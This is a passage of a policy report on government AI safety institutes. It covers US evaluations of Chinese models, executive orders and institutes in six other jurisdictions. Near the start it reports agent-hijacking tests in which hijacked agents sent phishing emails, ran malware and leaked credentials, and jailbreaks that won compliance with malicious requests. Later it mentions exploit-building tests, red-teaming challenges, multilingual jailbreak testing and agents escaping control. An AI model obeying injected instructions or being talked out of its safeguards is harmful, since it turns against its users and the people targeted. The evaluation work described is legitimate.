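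The security results were more striking. In an agent hijacking test, evaluators give a model a task to do with software tools, then expose it to hostile instructions meant to divert it. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated workplace, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. When testers used a common jailbreak, which is wording that gets around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

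Lutnick used the evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The next DeepSeek evaluation counts against any suspicion that staff wrote what they were told to write.

#### How staff measured an eight-month gap

In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on May 1, 2026, the center put DeepSeek's new model about eight months behind the American frontier. The company's own figures implied a gap of about two months. To get one number from many tests, staff borrowed a technique that examiners use to grade students. Each model *i* has an ability score θ*i* and each task *j* has a difficulty score δ*j*. The chance that the model solves the task is

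p*ij* = σ(θ*i* − δ*j*), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability score equals the task's difficulty score. Staff fitted these scores to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the rescaled chart, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are more than ten times DeepSeek's.

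The size of the gap depends a good deal on the choice of tests. In mathematics the two models were within three percentage points on all three benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored much higher on a private software test (78% to 44%), on abstract puzzles (79% to 46%) and on hacking challenges (71% to 32%, the lower figure being an estimate from a subset of runs). DeepSeek left those tests out of its own report. The center fixed its set of tests before it saw any results, so the charge of picking favorable benchmarks applies more to DeepSeek than to the government.

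Staff also reversed their earlier finding on price. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The office would have been unlikely to volunteer this result if its purpose were to make American companies look good.

#### Speech work under another name

In the 2025 evaluation, staff also asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted how often the answers repeated Chinese Communist Party (CCP) claims that they judged inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) also reported. The absolute rates were modest. In one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading CCP talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek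 AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

The center repeated the exercise that winter on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and named the measure the "CCP alignment score". The score is the average share of party talking points that a model agrees with when answering a question from the dataset. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports scores of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, with very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic. Because staff had enlarged the set of questions, these scores can't be compared with DeepSeek's from September.

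This is research on misinformation, although the center classifies it as work on censorship and foreign influence. Evaluators had to decide which political claims were false and then score models for repeating them. Kyle had said that scientists at the British institute should not make similar judgments about bias, and Lutnick had opened his statement by denouncing censorship. Lutnick could fairly reply that measuring a foreign government's influence over a product is different from policing what Americans think. The center did not remove any content, and a company building a news service on a Chinese model would want to know these figures.

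Still, the method is not specific to China. It requires a list of claims, a set of questions and a scoring rule, and the 2025 test also included American models as the comparison group. A similar list of false claims in American politics would have been close to what "misinformation" meant in 2023. Trump handled the politics of American models separately, in a July 2025 order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing.

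The center has published no such score in its later evaluations of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Concern about hacking had grown by then, which may be why.

| Chinese model, date published | Capability | Security and safeguards | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Much easier to hijack and jailbreak than US models | Four times as many misleading party narratives as US models |
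| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Modest gain over DeepSeek V3.1 | No results | Agreed with 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the US frontier | No results | No results |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 | Resisted public hijacking attacks; helped to build software exploits | No results |

### Wider access and a chemistry test

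The center gained access to American models over the same period. The old institute had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The center later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In May 2026, the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that the new agreements allow assessment after a model's release as well as before.

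CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives some idea of how useful this access is. It compares GLM-5.2 with American models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had opened to only about 40 organizations because of its hacking skills. CAISI staff ran Mythos Preview with its outer layer of safeguards switched off. They gave it 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser and asked it to build the most powerful attack it could from each. Mythos Preview reached 57% of the possible milestones, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

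The evaluators also tested which requests GLM-5.2 would agree to. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused on 10 tasks that involved building an exploit step by step with no stated bad intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its refusals, as the evaluators acknowledged, so these results show only how easily people can misuse it through prompts.

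DualChem, which Scale AI published in October 2026, covers the same gray area in chemistry. Experts chose its 600 questions, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and doctoral-level reviewers checked them. The requests in older tests are mostly plainly harmful, but DualChem's questions could come from a student or a poisoner, because the same procedure can make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, with the best at roughly 67%.

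Scale's researchers expected models to refuse questions when the risk was high and the benefit low, and were surprised to find no such pattern. Even models that recognized a question as potentially dual-use usually answered it. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the firm could build similar tests in "any domains" the government cares about, so the test covers chemistry because officials asked for it, not because the method is limited to it.

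### The NSA gets the classified tests

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He had nearly signed a similar order in late May, with AI executives already invited to the Oval Office. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against that order overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". The signed version cut the government's early access to new models from up to 90 days to 30.

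The order's division of labor matters most for the center, which the order doesn't mention. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, assigns the classified hacking benchmarks jointly to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult several other officials, including NIST's director. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Trump named four parties for the NSA to consult on that decision, and NIST is not among them. The Treasury also leads a new clearinghouse in which the government and companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

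The center still has security work, since the order covers hacking ability and leaves responsibility for biology and chemistry unchanged. Lutnick had already limited the center to leading unclassified evaluations, so Trump was partly filling a gap. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) still describes the center as having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. Commerce also remained prominent in practice. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick's teams led the technical talks between the government and Anthropic over a jailbreaking problem that had led to the suspension of the company's top models that June. The NSA, the Treasury and two White House offices also took part.

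The NSA now makes the consequential decision of whether a model crosses the threshold, even though the center may run a better hacking test than anyone else in government. The NSA uses a benchmark that outsiders cannot inspect, and the voluntary framework built on the order is also unpublished. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over the key papers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

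Critics attacked the order from opposite sides. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, considered it a win for the "military-industrial complex" and doubted that the arrangement was really voluntary. He also warned that officials could use such open-ended orders to gain influence over how companies handle content. The order gives no power over content, so his concern is how later officials might use it. That concern still matters for anyone who moves AI testing to the intelligence agencies to keep politics out of it, because outsiders would struggle to notice if those agencies widened the tests.

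### A publication halt with exceptions

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that his administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. According to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), the news intensified the debate in Washington over who should assess powerful models.

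Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and asked them to let the center work alongside it and, "to the extent possible", publish. His case was about competition with China. He argued that the center's public reports had shown where Chinese models trail American ones and had warned businesses away from unsafe products. He did not mention bias or privacy, and did not need to, because the administration's own goals already gave it a reason to publish.

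The center published again three weeks later, when NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on July 17. It then published an evaluation of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. NIST also lists joint work with the British institute from around that time. So ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, went too far in stating that the center "has stopped publishing its research".

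The most likely explanation is that the White House restricted reports about American companies' models but allowed reports about Chinese ones. American models were not left out entirely, because the GLM-5.2 assessment includes scores for Mythos Preview and for other models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, members of Congress asked why the center's reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped. If the pattern holds, a hospital choosing between two American models will learn less from its government than one considering a Chinese model.

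Guidance on methods has also continued. In the autumn the center published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate AI. Given the year's reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control, this comes close to covering loss of control, which was missing from Lutnick's list in 2025. NIST's draft guide on measuring uplift followed in November.

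### Two directors, a new name and a flat budget

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, adds that the White House had only then realized he had worked there. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's account, in which Burns was still going through onboarding when Commerce picked someone else. The only reason it quotes is a wish to go in a different direction.

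Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk". Even so, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview. The episode made hiring harder for the center. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so ruling out people who have worked at one of them removes many of the candidates who know how such models work.

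His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He was in charge when the center announced its new company agreements in May, and he resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In early November the center still had no permanent director. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become head of NIST on June 30, was doing both jobs.

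The second renaming came from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", which dates to at least July 2025, and had nothing to do with these troubles. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea from an offhand remark through an online poll to a speech at the United Nations on September 22, 2026. A week later Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" and "will not acknowledge" the older term. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by September 30, and the center became CAISSI. Unlike Lutnick's renaming, this one left the center's list of tasks largely unchanged.

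The change in who directs the center's staff matters more than its new name. On October 12 Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier, the report said, which was around the time Burns arrived and left. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the arrangement was informal.

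Some critics fear that officials so close to the president might soften findings that embarrass the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such decisions to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think the move could bring the center influence and perhaps money, which it needs. The center receives $10 million a year, the same as in 2024–25 and about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It has since added three more companies and a series of Chinese models to its workload. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to increase the center's funding.

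## How do other governments divide societal harms and catastrophic risks?

Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, France and the European Union each have an AI institute or an office that does similar work, and none renamed it after Britain and the United States renamed theirs in 2025. Canada, Japan and Singapore still include bias, fairness or misinformation in that work. South Korea and the EU regulate AI by law and leave many everyday uses of AI to officials outside the institute or office. A security secretariat has helped run France's institute from the start.

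Some governments are giving security more emphasis without renaming their institutes. Canada now describes its cooperation with Britain as "AI security", and Japan's prime minister wants a much larger institute that concentrates on security.

### Canada: a broad program of grants

Canada's institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). It is separate from the American center, which adopted the same initials, CAISI, seven months later. The Canadian institute is an office within the federal industry ministry and works with companies by agreement. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), which prepares the minister for questions in Parliament, mentions one such agreement with the Canadian developer Cohere.

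Most of the research happens outside that office. The National Research Council runs 13 government-directed projects, according to the briefing. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, funds projects that academics propose. The government awarded CIFAR C$27 million for this, equal to more than half of the AI institute's founding budget.

The CIFAR program's scope is about as wide as the British institute's was in 2023. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) lists algorithmic bias, discrimination, disinformation, cyberattacks, unreliable information and the loss of human control. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute describes its own work more narrowly. Its website lists synthetic content, including impersonation and fraud, and systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". It does not list bias or discrimination,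 so in practice work on them depends on which grants CIFAR awards.

So far CIFAR and the National Research Council have supported work on all the main types of risk:

- On societal harms, one team is trying to reduce dialect bias against linguistic minorities, another is building a system that helps civil society groups detect coordinated disinformation, and a third is studying how companion chatbots affect vulnerable users.
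- On security, the Research Council has worked on detecting deepfakes, which criminals use for impersonation.
- On loss of control, the Council has a project on the risks of autonomous agents, and Canada agreed in July 2025 to a C$1 million partnership with the British institute on alignment.

These are small sums. CIFAR spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects in 2025, or about C$200,000 each.

The program has also moved toward more extreme risks. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that in February 2025 its directors planned to start with known and emerging risks and leave existential risk aside. The alignment partnership followed five months later. CIFAR (2026) has since backed a statistician, Bei Jiang, who studies "long-tail failures", the rare cases in which a model breaks its own safety rules. A test of a few hundred prompts may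 miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, though a popular chatbot would produce it every day. Jiang is applying statistical methods designed for rare events, which evaluators of language models seldom use. These methods could measure how often a model gives racist answers or helps a poisoner, even if it rarely does either.

In June 2026 Canadian ministers promised C$50 million to expand their institute's tracking of risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations" of models. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) does not state whether this comes on top of the 2024 budget. The strategy leaves most societal harms to legislation. Ministers plan new privacy and online safety laws, and promise to protect vulnerable groups from algorithmic bias through updated laws and standards. Peter Kyle also pointed to other programs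 when the British institute stopped working on bias. Canada's plan goes further because laws can bind companies, but it depends on Parliament passing the bills.

Canada and Britain signed a "Science of AI Safety Partnership" in 2024, but when they renewed it in October 2026, they called it a partnership on AI security. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) describes plans to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, explore staff exchanges and coordinate evaluations. The plans also include "societal resilience". When Anthropic gave Canada access to Mythos Preview, the model with strong hacking skills, it did so through the national cybersecurity agency, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. So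 in Canada, as in the US, an intelligence agency does some of the most sensitive work, whatever the institute's remit.

### Japan: guidance for businesses

Japan set up its institute in February 2024. It mainly produces guides and tools that companies can use to test their own systems, and it has no power to fine anyone or approve a product. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), 12 ministries and agencies take part, including the police and the defense, health and agriculture ministries, along with five research and technology organizations. The secretariat is based at one of those five, the IPA, which is an agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets policy. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also the chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

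The Japan AI Safety Institute has a wide remit, unsurprisingly given how many ministries are involved. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety as a state in which people maintain safety and fairness, protect privacy, keep systems secure and provide enough information for others to verify them. The aim is to reduce "societal risks", including physical, psychological and economic ones. The definition does not mention weapons or loss of control, though "physical" risks could cover both. An earlier task list from the institute (2025) included both cybersecurity and countermeasures against disinformation.

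Japan's institute published guides to evaluation and red-teaming in 2024, then found that companies struggled to turn the general advice into specific questions, assemble a dataset and work out how to run the test. In September 2025 it released free software with ready-made tests and data that companies can adapt. About ten companies joined a task force to suggest improvements. In Britain, by contrast, government staff test the most powerful systems themselves. Japan's institute still lists in-house evaluation ability as something to develop.

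The Japan AI Safety Institute's other publications cover both security and societal harms. On security, it has published a catalog of known attacks on AI systems. On societal harms, an October 2025 report extended its attention from a product's users to society at large. In a January 2026 guide to AI incidents, the institute tells organizations to assume that something will go wrong and prepare to limit the damage, which applies to both categories. In July 2026 it revised its 2024 evaluation guide, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド*, to cover AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf and so do more harm when they malfunction.

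None of this shows that the Japanese institute's remit has narrowed since 2025, but it may narrow as the institute grows. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* reports that the prime minister has indicated plans to expand the institute to around 200 staff, roughly the size of the British one, with a focus on security and evaluation. The Japanese status report says the US had "further expanded" the scope of AI safety to include national security. The American change looked like an addition from Japan, where security mainly meant protecting AI systems from attack.

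### Singapore: the same test in more languages

In May 2024, Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research center, as its AI safety institute. The National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, fund the center, and Nanyang Technological University hosts it (IMDA, *Redefining AI safety*, 2026). The institute does research and helps develop policy but doesn't regulate AI companies.

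Singapore has published some of the most direct government testing for bias. In late 2024, IMDA and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recruited more than 350 people from nine Asian countries to provoke biased answers from four language models, including versions of Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, using prompts in English and regional languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) presents the exercise as support for the international network's testing. Participants from the region were essential to the design because a tester in California may not recognize a stereotype about a particular ethnic group in Indonesia.

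Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* reports that a single prompt produced the biased answer in 86.1% of the bias incidents, and that nearly 70% of incidents occurred in regional languages. The first figure matters more because it suggests that people can come across these answers without any skill in manipulating models. But both figures are shares of the incidents found by testers who were looking for bias, so neither measures how often ordinary users would encounter it. The language figure also depends on how much testing took place in each language, so it doesn't by itself prove that a model is more biased in Thai than in English.

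A later edition of the challenge tested the security of chatbots instead of bias. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that testers could exploit models' helpfulness with clever wording that got around the safeguards, and that the problem was worse in regional languages. So Singapore has also added security work, though its institute kept its name. Language testing addresses both societal harms and security risks, since weak safeguards in Malay could let through an ethnic slur or help a fraudster write a convincing message.

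### South Korea: an institute inside a regulatory law

South Korea is the only one of the five countries with a general AI law that provides for its institute. The government launched the institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body, and the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the institute's task under the law as researching and analyzing safety risks. The amended act took effect in January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists the institute under Article 12, with "safety" still in its English name.

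South Korea's AI institute has expertise, but the enforcement powers belong to the ministry. Companies that defy a corrective order or refuse a government inspection can be fined, although the ministry promised a one-year grace period, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, said it was "not a regulatory agency" and would help Korean companies expand abroad. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation* also reported a staff shortage, which it linked to the institute's position under ETRI. An early result was a consortium of 24 companies, universities and other organizations that agreed to share safety methods.

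The act itself covers both catastrophic risks and societal harms. It imposes safety duties on developers of frontier AI, which officials called a world first in Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, shows that the act also has a category of "high-impact" uses, which includes student assessment and other areas that affect basic human rights. The law therefore covers a biased grading system bought by a school, even if the institute never tests such systems.

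Whether the institute should test such systems is disputed. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) proposed amending Article 12 so that the institute could evaluate AI already in use in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. ITIF, an American think tank, generally favors lighter regulation and wanted these tests to replace rules triggered by the amount of computing power used in training. But its proposal would still have given the institute more work on everyday harms.

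### France: four existing bodies and a security secretariat

France created its institute, INESIA, on January 31, 2025, two weeks before the British renaming. INESIA brings together four existing bodies without forming a new legal one: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a group of government data scientists who support regulators. The prime minister's secretariat for defense and national security leads it jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise department. Its members provide its staff and money.

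The Wikipedia entry *Artificial intelligence safety institute* translates the French institute's name as the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, but *sécurité* also means safety, so France never had to choose between the two English words. The institute's announced tasks were to analyze systemic risks to national security, help apply AI regulation and evaluate models' performance and reliability. Discrimination is not listed, though helping to apply regulation could include it because EU rules on AI protect fundamental rights.

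Before INESIA existed, French plans centered on Inria and LNE. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* recorded that they were to develop new evaluations and run regular rounds of testing. ActuIA noted that the defense secretariat and ANSSI took part in creating INESIA, and they brought in the security side. French evaluators have since taken part in the international network's joint tests. In November 2026 France and Canada both joined the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which uses each of the contested words and calls for advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

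### The EU AI Office: a regulator with a wide definition

The EU AI Office is the only one of the six that can itself investigate and penalize a developer. The European Commission set it up within its digital department in 2024, and more than 125 people worked there by 2025. The office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which places the strictest duties on models with "systemic risk". The act presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. The act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission, acting through the office, could demand information, test models, order changes and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

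The legal definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so large-scale discrimination by a model could qualify. The office's code of practice of July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists only four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Bias isn't one of the four, though signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

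The code's list is close to what the British institute has studied since it was renamed, and both include persuasion. But European lawmakers, unlike Britain's, wrote separate rules for societal harms. The act classes software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers as "high-risk", and national authorities supervise most such products. The code also has chapters on transparency and copyright, which neither the British nor the American government assigned to its institute.

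### The six compared

| Body and founding date | Parent | Powers and published resources | Risks named | Outputs by type of risk | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's institute, November 2024 | Industry ministry | No fines; C$50 million over five years, and C$50 million promised in 2026 | Fraud, synthetic content, dangerous systems and human oversight; bias and disinformation through CIFAR | Societal: dialect bias project. Security: deepfake detection. Loss of control: alignment research | Same name; more security cooperation |
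| Japan's institute, February 2024 | Cabinet Office council; secretariat in the IPA | No fines; about 200 staff planned | Fairness, privacy, security, transparency | Societal: report on social effects. Security: catalog of attacks. Several: evaluation guide and software | Same name; security focus planned |
| Singapore's institute, May 2024 | IMDA and research foundation; hosted by a university | No fines; funded by both parents | Trust, data privacy, safe use of AI | Societal: IMDA's bias challenge. Security: IMDA's chatbot challenge. Several: multilingual tests | Same name; security tests added |
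| South Korea's institute, November 2024 | ETRI, under the science ministry | No fines; the ministry enforces the law | Safety risks of AI, in general terms | Several: consortium of 24 organizations; multilingual tests | Same name; legal basis from 2026 |
| France's INESIA, January 2025 | Defense secretariat and economy ministry | No fines; staff and money from member bodies | National security, reliability, support for regulation | Several: joint tests with other institutes | Same name |
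| EU AI Office, 2024 | European Commission | Can fine developers; more than 125 staff in 2025 | Health, safety, security, fundamental rights, society | Catastrophic risks and manipulation: code of practice. Societal: its copyright and transparency chapters | Same name; enforcement powers from August 2026 |

The parent ministry doesn't explain much of the variation in the table. France fits the idea that institutes under security ministries favor security work, since it has the clearest security parent and names national security first. But Canada's institute belongs to an industry ministry and funds research on dialect bias, while the US center belongs to the Commerce Department and lists no societal topics. The British institute was in the same science and technology department before and after it dropped bias, so its parent can't explain that decision either.

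A separate rights regulator might make it easier for an institute to leave out discrimination, but the regulators in Britain and the US didn't make anyone narrow the mandate. Both countries already had equality regulators in 2023, when they wanted their institutes to look at discrimination, though these regulators may have helped later ministers answer critics. Japan and Singapore have no national human rights commission, and both have official AI safety programs that deal with fairness. South Korea has a commission, and the EU has national equality bodies as well as the AI Act's rules on hiring and credit. Canada is an exception, because it has a human rights commission and a privacy commissioner and still supports research on bias through its institute.

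The presence of a leading developer is a more promising explanation, mainly because of access. An institute that can't test a model before its release can still write guides, award grants and examine products that anyone can buy. Those methods are better suited to studying bias and misinformation than to finding a new weapons capability. Japan and Singapore have companies and public bodies that build models, but none that competes with the American leaders, and their institutes largely use these methods. On this view, their programs are broad partly because their access is limited, and more money and access would shift them toward security. Japan's expansion plan is consistent with that. But Canadian ministers describe their country as home to one of "a handful of frontier model companies" (Cohere), and Canada's program is the broadest of all.

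Six cases, or eight with Britain and the US, are too few to establish why governments divide the risks as they do. Several explanations fit the same countries, and each has at least one clear exception. The governments also copy and advise one another, so Canada and Britain may have similar remits more because of a shared agreement than because of similar circumstances at home.

### The international network drops "safety"

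Much of that exchange happens through a network that ten members launched in San Francisco on November 21, 2024. The members were the institutes or government offices responsible for AI safety in the five countries above (France had not yet created INESIA), the EU, the US, the UK, Australia and Kenya. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes them as technical organizations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. They agreed to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at different stages of development. One of their first shared research subjects was synthetic content, such as deepfakes, which was dropped from the US center's own list in June 2025. Canada and Australia published a research agenda for it that July.

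In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the "re-focus" to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name.

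The new name refers to a method and doesn't mention any kind of harm. This probably made it easier to keep everyone in the group, since Britain and the US had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names and several other members had kept it, but all of them could agree that tests should be reliable. The American center stayed, and Japan's institute still listed all ten members in July 2026. A group focused on measurement doesn't have to decide whether its members should test for bias or for bioweapons risks, and it has less reason to object when a member stops testing for one of them.

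Before the renaming, for example, Singapore, Japan and the UK led joint tests of whether models' safeguards hold up in different languages, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute describes in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The participants tested two models that anyone can download, in ten languages including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, nonviolent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Canada contributed the work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. A language model graded the answers, and human speakers reviewed them.

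The strength of the safeguards varied with both the language and the type of harm. The automated grader's reliability also varied, which is more awkward for testers because a model with weak safeguards will look safe if the grader misreads a harmful answer in Farsi as a refusal. The teams also found that literal translation wasn't enough. A prompt about fraud, for instance, may need to mention a payment system used in the target country, or the model will be answering an easier question. The teams recommended translations adapted to the local culture, tougher checks on automated graders and clearer instructions for human reviewers.

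## Why did AI bias and content moderation become partisan subjects in the United States?

Work on AI bias and misinformation became partisan because of an older dispute about social media. Many Republicans believe federal officials pressed platforms to remove conservative speech during the pandemic and the 2020 election, and by 2024 they saw the same thing starting in AI policy. Meanwhile, Democrats had written equity into AI policy, tying it to their party's wider program on race and sex.

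*Partisan coding* is the process by which people come to see a subject as belonging to one political party. After Trump returned to office in 2025, his officials dropped fairness from the US institute's research agreements. They kept the word "bias" but used it to mean political slant that developers build into a model, a meaning that is now part of federal contracts.

### How a dispute over social media reached AI

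Both subjects initially had some Republican support. In December 2020 Trump signed an order on trustworthy AI that told agencies to follow civil rights law when they used AI. Voters of the two parties also once held similar views on false information online. In 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 40% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans wanted the government to restrict it, even if that limited people's freedom to publish. By the summer of 2021, 65% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans wanted this.

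By the second survey, the country had been through the pandemic and a disputed election, and federal officials had often contacted platforms about posts they considered false. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) describes a monthslong White House campaign to make Facebook, Google and Amazon remove books, videos and posts. Committee staff concluded that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies by the end of 2021 in response to the administration's criticism.

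Missouri and Louisiana sued over similar contacts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2024 for lack of standing, because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury that the officials caused and a court order could fix. In March 2026 Trump's Justice Department settled with the two states. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the settlement permanently bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the cybersecurity agency CISA from coercing social media companies to remove content.

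People still disagree about what Missouri v. Biden proved. Senator Eric Schmitt, who brought the case as Missouri's attorney general, announced through his office that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored protected speech (*Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case*, 2026). Renée DiResta, a former Stanford researcher whose own work House Republicans had investigated, replied that the decree is a negotiated settlement with no judicial finding and no admission, so it doesn't conclude that (*What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, 2026). She is right about the law. But the officials were never cleared either, and the Louisiana Attorney General can quote three dissenting justices who saw "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign".

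House Republicans also investigated researchers outside government. One report concerned federal officials' work with Stanford University before the 2020 election. The New York Sun's sympathetic article *Congressional Report on Social Media Censorship Unravels the Government’s ‘Ministry of Truth’* quotes the report's central charge that efforts against foreign influence "quickly mutated to include domestic — that is, American — speech".

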